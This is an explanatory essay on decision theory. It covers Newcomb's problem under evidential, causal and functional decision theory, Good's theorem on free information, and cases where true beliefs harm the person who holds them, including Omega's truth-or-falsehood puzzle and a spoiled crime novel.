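# Harmful truths and predictors in decision theory when beliefs are part of the payoff

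## Expected utility, predictors and the value of information

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure of relevant facts. In its standard form, the agent cares about what happens, and her beliefs matter only because they affect what she does. She can then never expect free, true information to hurt her, since at worst she can ignore it. But philosophers and economists have described cases in which such information does hurt. Sometimes the agent cares about her own state of mind, as when a reader learns the murderer's name and loses the suspense she wanted from the novel. Sometimes another being has predicted what she will do, learn or believe, and has arranged the situation based on that prediction. Some cases have both features.

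### Credence and expected utility

An agent's *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 (she is certain it is false) to 1 (she is certain it is true). Her *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by her credence in the state of the world that would produce it:

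EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(A, S₂) + …

The *states* S₁, S₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, and exactly one of them is actual. U(A, S) is the utility of doing act A when state S holds. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the formula in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum. The bettor gains $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose her utility equals the money she gains and her credence in a win is 0.4. Betting then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.20 and not betting has one of 0, so she doesn't bet.

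The horse runs the same race whether or not she bets, but the formula needs more care when the act and the state are connected. In a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She mistakenly treats passing as independent of whether she studies, and reasons that she shouldn't study because she would have more fun not studying whether or not she passes. Schwarz gives her a 90% credence that she will pass if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Her utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Using the credences that go with each act, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

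Nobody disputes that verdict, because studying causes passing. The disagreement is about acts that are evidence for a state but don't influence it. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) still lets the weights vary with the act in these cases, and recommends the act that would be the best news about the results. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) lets the weights vary only where the act makes a causal difference, and recommends the act that can be expected to bring about the best results.

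### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for telling the two theories apart, and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed it in a 1969 paper. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent standing before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a 99% accuracy record put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and she has since left. In later puzzles of this kind, the predictor is often called Omega.

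A follower of EDT treats each choice as evidence about what is in box B. If she one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, which gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full, which gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure, but give $990,000 for the same sum two pages later.) With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

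A follower of CDT observes that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If her credence that it is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is. But the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so an agent who acts on it will nearly always find box B empty.

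Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure, and chooses as if she were setting that output wherever the procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work they give the same answer to the same sum, so it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing without the other. In the same way, when an FDT agent imagines herself two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it.

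| Theory | Box B only | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B only |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B only |

EDT and FDT give the same numbers here for different reasons, and they can disagree when the correlation doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of FDT and CDT smoke, since the lesion contains no model of their decision procedure and their choice doesn't affect whether they have it.

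Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take only box B tend to leave richer. Schwarz presents the two-boxers' argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside box B. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes, because the agent then still gets the thousand if box B is empty, and gets the thousand on top of the million if it is full. So the agent already knows what a better-informed friend would advise, and can follow the advice without hearing it. Two-boxers explain the difference in winnings by saying that the people who left with $1,000 never had a chance to win a million. Schwarz compares them to dark-haired people in a game that pays a million to blondes for pressing a button marked "blonde". Yudkowsky and Soares reject such comparisons, replying that Newcomb's predictor pays people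 for what she predicts they will do, which is up to them in a way that hair colour is not.

To apply FDT, an agent needs to know which things in the world depend on the output of her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general method for working this out, which matters for harder cases, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In the version they prefer, the agent selects a whole *policy*, a rule fixed in advance that specifies what to do after each thing she might observe. This refinement makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem, because she observes nothing before she chooses.

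### Good's theorem

The result about free information is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, under a theory on which each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that an agent who gathers the extra evidence before acting can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) lists among Good's forerunners Frank Ramsey, in a note he left unpublished, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

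Suppose an agent can choose from a set of acts now, or first learn the answer to some question at no cost and then choose from the same set. Good's theorem is that, under assumptions set out below, learning first has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. It has more unless the same act would be best, or tied for best, after every answer she might get.

For the proof, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible answers. When the agent learns E she *conditionalises*: she replaces her credence in each state S by her old credence in S conditional on E, that is, Cr(S and E) divided by Cr(E). Write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A by these new credences. Exactly one answer is true, so the expected utility that an act has now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after the various answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. If A* is the best act by her present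 credences, then choosing now is worth

Cr(E₁) × EU(A* | E₁) + Cr(E₂) × EU(A* | E₂) + …

An agent who learns first will pick the best act for whichever answer she gets. Learning first is therefore worth

Cr(E₁) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | E₁) + Cr(E₂) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | E₂) + …

where maxⱼ picks out the highest value among the available acts. A* is still available after every answer, so the best act is then at least as good as A*. Each term in the second sum is thus at least as large as the term above it, and so is the total. In words, the average of the best values is at least the best average value. It is easy to get this backwards, and Schwarz does so in a blog post on the theorem, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, though the rest of his argument needs it the right way round.

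Ahmed and Salow illustrate why the inequality holds with an example. A government that wants to maximise total net income can apply one of several tax regimes to the whole country, or it can apply to each state of the union the regime that works best there. The second scheme can't do worse, because in every state it does at least as well as any uniform regime would.

Suppose the bettor on Red Rum can hear a tipster's forecast before deciding. She thinks it 40% likely that he will forecast a win. If he does, her credence in a win will rise to 0.7; if he forecasts a loss, it will fall to 0.2. These figures fit her present credence, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. Without the tip, she doesn't bet and expects 0. With it, she bets only if he forecasts a win, and the bet is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40. Before she hears the forecast, the tip is therefore worth 0.4 × $0.40 + 0.6 × 0 = $0.16.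 If his forecasts never raised her credence in a win above one half, she would stay out whatever he said, and the tip would neither raise nor lower her expectation.

Good's theorem holds only in expectation. On these figures, there is a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.3) that the tipster forecasts a win, she bets, and the horse loses, leaving her a dollar worse off than if she hadn't heard the tip. The theorem allows true evidence to mislead an agent, but it rules out her expecting, by her own estimate, to do worse overall for having it.

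### What the theorem assumes

"Free" means that getting the information requires giving up nothing, whether money, time or opportunities. The proof also depends on four assumptions. Skyrms spells out most of them in *The Value of Knowledge*. Schwarz questions the rest, as do Ahmed and Salow.

1. Learning does not change the value of any act in any state. If Red Rum wins, a winning bet pays a dollar whether or not the bettor heard the tip.
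2. Choosing to learn does not change the states. Skyrms's example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
3. The later self conditionalises and maximises expected utility, and the agent is certain beforehand that she will.
4. The things one might learn form a *partition*: exactly one of them will be learned, and each is incompatible with all the others.

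The first assumption is the one that fails when beliefs are part of the payoff. The proof uses a single number, U(A, S), for the value of an act in a state, both before and after the agent learns something. If knowing the weather in advance would make a person enjoy a holiday less, the same holiday in the same weather has two different values, depending on whether the person knew the forecast.

Predictors raise doubts about the second. A predictor who foresaw whether the agent would look may have set up the boxes accordingly, so that looking is correlated with a different state of the world without causing it. Whether Good's theorem still holds depends partly on the decision theory. Skyrms argues that it holds for CDT in its most general form, provided that the information is really free and tells the agent only about the states. He argues that it fails for EDT, where the choice to look can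 itself be bad news. Schwarz is not convinced that the theorem holds for CDT and offers cases, some involving predictors, that he takes to be counterexamples.

The third assumption is stronger than it seems. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be wise to refuse the experiment. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that ordinary agents also have good reasons to be uncertain how they will update, and that this uncertainty can rationally require them to turn down free and relevant information. The assumption also requires the agent to maximise expected utility. Some philosophers and economists defend rules that give extra weight to avoiding risk, and Ahmed and Salow show that an agent with such preferences may want to decide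 before she learns. She sees a little more evidence as a gamble, because it may lead her further from the truth.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the fourth assumption with an unmarked clock. Its single hand points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a quick glance is reliable only to within one place. If the hand points at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53; if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. These two pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't belong to a partition. She can buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is odd, and another at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Before she looks, each is 50% likely to win, so she wants neither. After a glance at a hand on 52, two of her three remaining candidates are odd, so she bets on odd and loses. She will buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, and she can know this in advance.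 The example relies on a contested view of perception, that one can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what evidence it is. An agent who could tell that her evidence was "51, 52 or 53" would work out that the hand was on 52.

### Information hazards

Good's theorem concerns how an agent's own learning affects her expected utility. Harm from true information is a broader subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Many of the hazards he catalogues depend on what other people do with the information. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, for example, is dangerous because of who might read it. Such hazards don't contradict Good's theorem, since the harm doesn't come from the agent's own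 learning.

Two of Bostrom's types of information hazard are relevant here because in both, the truth harms the person who learns it, and the harm doesn't result from any decision she makes.

A *psychological reaction hazard* is the risk that information will lower someone's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or some other feeling. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has died in a distant war. If the letter telling her of his death arrives before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace.

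A *belief-constituted value hazard* is the risk that information will directly lower someone's well-being because having or lacking certain beliefs is part of what makes her life go well. For example, a person who values innocence for its own sake loses something of value when she learns something that ends it, regardless of how she feels afterwards.

An agent who can be harmed in either way has what economists call *belief-dependent utility*, meaning that how well things go for her depends on what she believes or knows as well as on what happens. Her utility function needs a third argument, B, for her beliefs, and becomes U(A, S, B). The first assumption of Good's theorem fails whenever learning changes B in a way that she cares about.

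Bostrom concedes that the two hazards are hard to tell apart in practice, since a belief that someone minds having will usually upset her too. On some accounts of well-being, it is bad for a person to live in ignorance of the things that matter most to her, so the dying mother gains something from the letter even though it grieves her. A sedative that took away all her grief but left the knowledge in place would separate the two hazards. It would remove the psychological reaction hazard, while any value or disvalue in the knowing itself would remain.

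## Omega's choice between a harmful truth and a helpful falsehood

In October 2012 a member of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, posted a puzzle that borrows Omega and the two boxes from Newcomb's problem but puts information in the boxes. The white box holds a true fact that the agent doesn't know, and the black box holds a false statement that she would reject if somebody simply told it to her. If she opens the black box, a machine in it reprograms her mind so that she believes the statement completely. She then comes to believe other falsehoods as she explains away whatever conflicts with it.

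Omega, which has somehow proved to her that it is trustworthy, tells her how it picked the contents. The white box contains the fact in its class that will do her the most long-term harm to learn, and the black box contains the falsehood that will do her the most long-term good to believe. The fact won't mislead her or make her probability estimates less accurate, and it comes with enough evidence for her to confirm it within a month. She has to open one of the boxes or Omega will kill her.

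Beneficial falsehoods aren't hard to find. One reader suggested Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Physicists have since replaced it, but a natural philosopher of a few centuries ago would have gained a great deal by believing it. The author's own real-life parallel was a drug that erases traumatic memories: the patient ends up with a less accurate picture of her past, but without the trauma. (Another reader doubted that it would work so neatly, since deleting the memory of an event doesn't delete all its traces.)

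### Why the decision theories agree

Some readers thought this was Newcomb's problem again. One argued that in both problems, a rational agent gives up a convenient principle to get a better result. In Newcomb's problem, that principle is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an act that does better than the alternatives in every state. Here it would be the principle that true beliefs are better than false ones.

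The problem resembles Newcomb's only superficially. Omega picked the fact and the falsehood by working out how each possible belief would affect the agent. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, it would have filled the boxes the same way whichever one it expected her to open. Her choice is therefore no evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT assign the same probabilities to the possible contents. FDT does too, because the contents don't depend on the output of her decision procedure. On the natural reading of Omega's announcement, opening the white box will lower her utility and opening the black box will raise it, so all three theories recommend the black box.

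Omega has to predict how she would behave after opening each box. A follower of FDT might wonder whether she could have got a milder truth by being the sort of person who takes bad news well, and perhaps she could. But however she responds to news, Omega has chosen the worst truth and the best falsehood for someone who responds that way, and the falsehood still leaves her better off.

One reader preferred the white box on the ground that Omega never states how much harm it will do. For all anyone knows, the damage amounts to three cents. The author replied that leaving this open was deliberate, and in fact the agent can compare the boxes without the figures. Let 0 be the utility of carrying on as she is. Some truths are trivial, so the worst truth can't be better than about 0. Some falsehoods are harmless, such as the claim that a particular twenty-digit number is prime, so the best falsehood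 can't be worse than about 0:

utility of the best falsehood ≥ 0 ≥ utility of the worst truth

If no truth can hurt her and no falsehood can help her, both are 0 and she may as well open either.

The missing figures matter only if the black box has some disutility, *c*, whichever falsehood Omega chooses. The agent may object to having a machine alter her mind, or to believing anything false. The black box is then better only if the benefit of the best falsehood plus the harm of the worst truth exceeds *c*. Most of the replies that are somewhat convincing are attempts to show that *c* is large.

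### Agents who value the truth

One reader pointed out that utility measures whatever the agent wants, including any satisfaction she takes in knowing the truth. If she values the truth highly enough, she will prefer even the worst truth to the best falsehood, and Omega can't construct the problem for her.

The author answered with an example in which the black box holds a long list of statements under the heading that everything on the list is true. Ninety-nine are true, and each corrects a mistake that the agent now makes. One is false and has no consequences. If she counts +1 for each mistake corrected and −*k* for the new one, the list is worth 99 − *k*. She turns it down only if *k* is more than 99, and in that case Omega could write a longer list. In the white box, the worst truth for such an agent might be one that introduces her to a fascinating problem she will never solve. It would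 leave her other beliefs as accurate as before, but take up the years in which she would have learned other things.

The list works against anyone who would accept one new error in exchange for enough truths, provided that Omega may put a list in the box (the post never defines the "class" from which it selects) and that the false item needs no further falsehoods to support it. It fails against an agent who would not accept a new error for any number of truths, and for her the problem really is impossible to construct. But she would have to refuse a trivial mistake about a twenty-digit number even if accepting it would correct all her other mistakes, and few people who say they put truth first would do that.

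A person might also care about pursuing the truth more than about possessing it. One reader would have opened the black box, but painfully, out of a wish to be someone who seeks the truth and acts on it. No list of truths removes that objection, because the objection is to consenting to the deception.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "utility". If it means everything the agent cares about, weighed together, then Omega's announcement that the black box has more of it already implies that she prefers the black box, so she has nothing left to decide. If it means her well-being, she can sensibly give some of it up for something she values more, as people do for their children. Readers who stood by the white box seem to have had well-being in mind. The next case, the spoiled novel, considers a utility function that includes knowledge itself.

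### Rewriting a mind

Some people hold that directly editing a person's thoughts and memories amounts to killing her. If they are right, the contented person who walks away from the black box isn't the one who opened it. An Omega that respected this view would find hardly any falsehoods that counted as good for the agent, and one that ignored it would, if the view is right, be killing her. One fix suggested in the thread is for Omega to drop the machine and instead arrange the agent's future so that she comes across misleading evidence and naturally draws the false conclusion. People acquire false beliefs this way all the time and survive, so the dilemma returns. The fix also prevents Omega from using unlimited editing to turn anyone into a being that feels constant pleasure and happens to believe one false thing. If Omega could do that, the puzzle would no longer have much to do with belief.

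Even if she survives, it matters whether we judge the result by what she cares about now or by what she will care about afterwards. *The Truth and Instrumental Rationality*, an essay on LessWrong, describes someone leading five people across a river on what he takes to be stepping stones. The stones are actually people, twenty of whom die, but he reaches the far bank pleased with himself. His values haven't changed, and he would be horrified to learn what he had done because he still cares about people. His satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well the falsehood served him, even by the values he has afterwards.

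The author explained in the thread that Omega applies the agent's present utility function to what will really happen. A belief like the one about the stones could therefore never be the best falsehood for someone who cares about strangers' lives. Using her present values makes sense because she is the one choosing. If her later values counted instead, the machine could make any belief a success by also giving her new desires that the belief satisfied. In discussing free information, Neth avoids this difficulty by holding the utility function fixed and setting aside experiences that change what a person wants.

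But a person's present values may be bad for her. One reader imagined a man brainwashed by a cult into wanting only to obey its leader. The worst truth by his utility function might be one that turned him against the leader, and he might eventually be glad to have learned it. The author accepted the example but warned that reversing a bad goal doesn't usually produce a good one. Someone who suspects that her own values are like the cultist's may not know which box would be better for her, even if she trusts Omega completely.

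None of this supports ordinary self-deception. *Lie to me?*, another LessWrong essay, grants that some false beliefs benefit the people who hold them, but objects that someone with an inaccurate picture of the world is badly placed to work out which ones. Omega works this out in the puzzle, whereas a person who deceives herself has to do it on her own. *The Truth and Instrumental Rationality* adds that one self-deception tends to lead to others.

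### How an accurate belief can do harm

Another reader asked how a fact that isn't misleading could lower anyone's utility. If the outside world stays the same, the knowledge itself must do the damage. If the world gets worse because the agent acts differently, it is strange that she acts worse when her estimates have only become more accurate.

Bad luck can explain how a truth harms someone only if she has had no warning. For example, a woman learns that the beach will be sunny, drives there and has an accident. The forecast was right, and an Omega that foresaw the accident could have chosen the forecast for that reason. But the agent in the puzzle knows that whatever the fact leads her to do will turn out worse, so she can open the white box and then act exactly as she would have without learning the fact. More generally, Good's theorem implies that at least one of its assumptions fails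 for any agent who believes Omega's announcement.

The assumption that learning doesn't change the value of any act can fail because what a person learns affects her feelings, as when a letter tells a mother that her son has died. It can also fail because the person valued not knowing. Bostrom lists "spoiler" hazards separately, and one reader of the puzzle gave a film's surprise ending as a trivial example of a truth people would rather not hear in advance.

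Harm can also come from how others react when the agent learns the truth. These cases violate the assumption that choosing to learn doesn't change the state of the world. In one reader's story, a believer learns that her religion is false, her family casts her out, and she wanders into the road in distress and is hit by a car. Another reader proposed an extreme case in which a second superintelligence waits for the agent to learn the fact and then rearranges the universe in the worst possible way, so that the content of the fact would hardly matter.

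Finally, the agent may be imperfect and act worse with a true belief than without it. The thread also has an example in which opening the white box releases a dart, and the terrible truth is that the dart contains poison. This example doesn't address the question, because the dart would hurt her just as much if she never learned about the poison.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

An agent can be hurt in the way an imperfect reasoner is merely because she suspects that she might be irrational. Good's proof requires her to be certain that she will conditionalise, and Neth gives several reasons why she shouldn't be. Whether she will is an empirical question about her own brain. She could have a stroke or take a drug that clouds her judgement, and she has no special reason to think she will avoid the common errors that psychologists have documented. She also couldn't revise her certainty by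 conditionalising, because if she gave zero credence to a lapse, it would stay at zero whatever she learned about herself. These reasons won't persuade strict subjective Bayesians, who accept no constraint on starting credences beyond the axioms of probability, but Neth points out that the axioms don't require certainty either.

In Neth's first example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice, and she can bet on the second toss. A bet on either side pays $1 if she is right and costs $2 if she is wrong. Each bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.50, so she declines both. Before deciding, she can see the first toss for free. The tosses are independent, but she gives some small credence ε to committing the gambler's fallacy if she looks, becoming 0.9 confident of tails after heads and 0.9 confident of heads after tails. She would then value a bet on the side she favors at 0.9 × 1 −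 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and take it. By her present credences, that bet is still worth −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look, however small ε is.

Ann loses nothing by refusing in that example, because the first toss is useless to her anyway. In the second it is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one toss she should be two-thirds confident that the next will land the same way. She can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she looks and conditionalises, she makes the small bet, worth 2/3 − 1/3 = $0.33. If she overreacts, she makes the large one, which by her present credences is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. Looking is then worth

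(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε,

where ε is now her credence that she will overreact. Without looking she can expect 0, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has the overreacting Ann become 0.9 confident that the coin will land the same way again. At exactly 0.9 both bets seem to her to be worth $0.80, so she has to be slightly more confident than that before she prefers the large one.)

Neth proves that if an agent gives positive credence to not conditionalising, there is some set of options for which she should refuse free information. The proof assumes that utilities can take any value in a range and that her failures to conditionalise aren't correlated with which act is actually best, as a clairvoyant's might be. This is far from a general case for ignorance, because the theorem doesn't show that anyone often faces such options, and in the second example Ann should look as long as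 she thinks an overreaction less than 1/7 likely. Neth's everyday examples involve people prone to overreact to weak evidence. An investor may do well not to check her portfolio every day, and a teacher may do well to mark essays without seeing the names.

Neth also thinks it can be rational to refuse to listen to a manipulator who says only true things, because the listener may suspect that she won't update properly on information designed to influence her. The fact in the white box is an extreme case of such information, but whether Neth's argument applies to it depends on what Omega means by promising that the fact isn't misleading. When Ann commits the gambler's fallacy, her estimate of the second toss becomes less accurate. If Omega promises that nothing like this will actually happen to the agent, mistakes like Ann's can't be the source of the harm. If it promises only that the fact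 wouldn't mislead a perfect reasoner, Omega would look for a fact that causes such mistakes. The post's wording favours the stricter promise. The fact would then have to make an imperfect agent act worse while her estimates stayed accurate, as it would if it led her to spend her life on the unsolvable problem.

### Whether to trust Omega

The case for the black box depends on believing Omega, and one reader asked what could prove Omega trustworthy to someone who didn't already trust it. That person could test Omega repeatedly, but a sufficiently clever liar would tell the truth in every test and lie only when it mattered.

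Doubt about Omega's honesty is a stronger reason to avoid the black box than the white one. The agent can check a fact from the white box herself, but if Omega is lying about the black box, she has let a liar alter her mind and may never find out. Suppose that by choosing black over white she gains *g* if Omega is honest and loses *L* if it isn't. She should open the black box only if her credence that Omega is honest is above *L*/(*g* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *g*, her credence must be above 0.9. Since the post sets no minimum for *g* and no limit on what a dishonest Omega might do, only certainty is sure to be enough. This is the best reason to open the white box, and the post rules it out only by stipulating that Omega has proved its honesty.

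Omega's motive is also unclear. The author described the offer as effectively a sucker's bet, in which Omega is trying to punish people who believe that no truth can harm them and no falsehood can help them. *Newcomb's Paradox at high stakes*, an essay that LessWrong's automatic filter rejected, raises a similar question about why Omega runs the test in Newcomb's problem, since it learns nothing if it already knows what the agent will do. The essay argues that this matters more as the stakes rise. With $900,000 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, an agent who reasons as EDT recommends should leave it behind only if she is more than 95% confident in the prediction. With $999,000, she has to be more than 99.95% confident, and the essay claims that no finite track record could justify that much confidence.

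The claim is too strong. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which reaches 99.95% after 1,998 correct predictions. But the rule assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones, and someone who has no idea what Omega wants has less reason to assume this. A track record would also be harder to interpret for the black box, because the people who have opened it are unreliable witnesses to whether Omega kept its word.

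The essay's remedy is to replace the money with knowledge. The transparent box stands for the satisfaction of settling a question by one's own reasoning. The opaque box stands for a revelation that only the predictor can give, and that it gives to people who have already committed themselves to its will. The essay bases this analogy on a passage in the Gospel of John. An agent with that commitment doesn't take both boxes, however much the transparent one contains. But this is only because she has stopped weighing the boxes against each other, so her case can't test a rule for weighing them.

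### A version in which the prediction matters

The decision theories recommend different choices once Omega's selection depends on which box it expects the agent to open. The following variant is an illustration invented for this report. Omega predicts the agent's choice with 90% accuracy, whichever box she opens. If it predicts white, it puts a welcome truth in the white box, worth 10 to her to know, and a delightful falsehood in the black box, worth 15 to her to believe. If it predicts black, it puts a distressing truth worth −5 in the white box and a falsehood worth 0, such as the one about the twenty-digit number, in the black box. These values account for everything she cares about, including how much she minds being deceived.

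| Omega's prediction | She opens white | She opens black |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 15 |
| Black | −5 | 0 |

If she follows EDT, opening white is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 and opening black is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.5, so she opens white. If she follows CDT and her credence that Omega predicted white is *p*, white is worth 15*p* − 5 and black is worth 15*p*. Black is better by 5 for every value of *p*, so she opens black and usually gets a falsehood that doesn't benefit her.

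Adding 5 to every entry in the table changes none of these comparisons and produces Newcomb's problem exactly, with 5 in place of the thousand dollars and 15 in place of the million. Because the sure gain is a third of the big prize instead of a thousandth, EDT favours white only if Omega's accuracy is above two-thirds, compared with 50.05% in the original problem.

When the prizes are beliefs, the welcome truth and the distressing one are both true regardless of Omega's prediction or the agent's choice. Her choice affects only whether she knows them, so the 10 and the −5 must measure what the knowledge is worth to her. Schwarz's friend, who has seen inside the boxes, would still advise her to take the extra 5 by opening black. But the friend couldn't explain the advice by describing what is in the white box, because that would give her the knowledge before she chose. With money, the agent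 can look before choosing, but this raises a separate problem.

A follower of FDT chooses a box based on how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega runs a model of her decision procedure, her choice of white also settles what the model most likely chose. Her figures are then the same as EDT's, 8.5 against 1.5, and she opens white. If Omega instead bases its predictions on a gene that people who like black boxes tend to have, the case resembles the smoking lesion, and she opens black.

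*Is Omega Impossible?*, a LessWrong discussion, describes a simpler predictor that asks people what they are going to do and believes them. It may well do better than chance, since some people are honest. Against this Omega, the agent should say she will open the white box, then open the black one instead. A follower of EDT can do the same, because once she remembers what she told Omega, her choice gives no further evidence about what is in the boxes.

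## The spoiled crime novel and the value of not knowing

A truth can hurt someone even when no predictor like Omega is involved. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) describes a theatregoer taking a taxi to a murder mystery. The driver threatens to tell her who the murderer is. He would be telling the truth, and listening would take no time or money, but she may still be willing to pay him to keep quiet.

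In their model, utility is a function of the state, the decision and the agent's *knowledge base*, which is everything she knows. With K for the knowledge base, the utility of act A in state S becomes U(A, S, K). Information is *cost-free* if learning it leaves all of these utilities unchanged. If K⁺ is her knowledge base after she learns it, then

U(A, S, K⁺) = U(A, S, K)

for every act and every state. On this definition, the cost of information includes whatever the agent loses by having it, so the murderer's name isn't cost-free even if the driver gives it away for nothing.

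Suppose the play is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the murderer and 4 if she does. She has a ticket and will go either way. She thinks the driver will keep quiet if she pays him, and will carry out his threat with probability *r* if she doesn't. Paying him an amount worth *t* leaves her with 10 − *t*, while refusing is worth 4*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 − 6*r*. To maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, she should pay whenever *t* is less than 6*r*, so up to 3 if she thinks he is as likely to be bluffing as not. Good's theorem would rule out paying only if learning the name didn't itself reduce her enjoyment. The name would then be worth exactly 0 to her, since it wouldn't change what she does with her evening.

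### The crime novel and the biography

In Schwarz's example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the unwelcome knowledge also changes what the agent chooses. A reader can have either a crime novel or a biography, and she prefers the novel because she likes suspense. Before choosing, she can look at a plot summary that names the villain. If she looks, she will prefer the biography. Schwarz adapted the case from *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016), which mentions a friend offering to reveal the end of the novel you are reading or the details of your surprise party.

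Suppose the villain is either the butler or the heiress. The reader thinks them equally likely and doesn't mind which it is. Her utilities are:

| | She doesn't know the villain | She knows the villain |
|---|---|---|
| Crime novel | 10 | 3 |
| Biography | 6 | 6 |

If she chooses now, she takes the novel and gets 10. If she reads the summary first, the novel is worth 3 to her whichever name she finds, so she takes the biography and gets 6. The expected value of looking first is therefore 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. This is 4 less than she gets by choosing now, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 4 to avoid the summary. Once she has looked, the biography is the right choice, and it keeps her loss to 4 instead of the 7 she would lose by reading the spoiled novel.

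Information about a book can be useful as well as harmful. Suppose now that there is a 25% chance that the novel has a feeble ending, in which case it is worth only 2 even to someone who doesn't know the villain. Without further information, the novel is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she picks it over the biography. A review that told her whether the ending was good and revealed nothing else would raise her expectation to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, because she would switch to the biography if the ending was bad. But if the review also lets slip enough of the plot to take *s* off the value of a good novel, reading it is worth

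0.75 × (10 − *s*) + 0.25 × 6 = 9 − 0.75*s*,

provided that *s* is small enough for her still to prefer a good novel to the biography. She should read the review if *s* is less than 4/3. The benefit that Good's theorem describes is still there, worth 1 to her, but she has to set it against the expected cost of knowing too much.

Partial disclosure of this kind is common. Bostrom recalls that when work made his father miss an important football match, his father would avoid all news of the result so that he could enjoy the repeat. His grandfather, who had watched the match live, could never resist dropping hints, and his father would guess who had won. Spoilers harm a person's enjoyment. Bostrom classes them as a special kind of disappointment, which makes them a psychological reaction hazard.

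The utilities in the table are stipulated, and whether real readers enjoy a spoiled novel less is an empirical question. The Association for Psychological Science's *Spoiler Alert* describes a study at the University of California, San Diego, in which spoilers seemed to increase people's enjoyment of stories, including mysteries and stories with an ironic twist. If a reader resembled those subjects, she would be avoiding the summary because she had wrongly predicted her own feelings. The counterexample still holds, because it needs only one possible reader who enjoys the book less after reading the summary. The finding also wouldn't settle whether to read the summary for someone who wants to work out the villain herself and would mind being told even if she then enjoyed the book more.

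### Learning that one knows the plot

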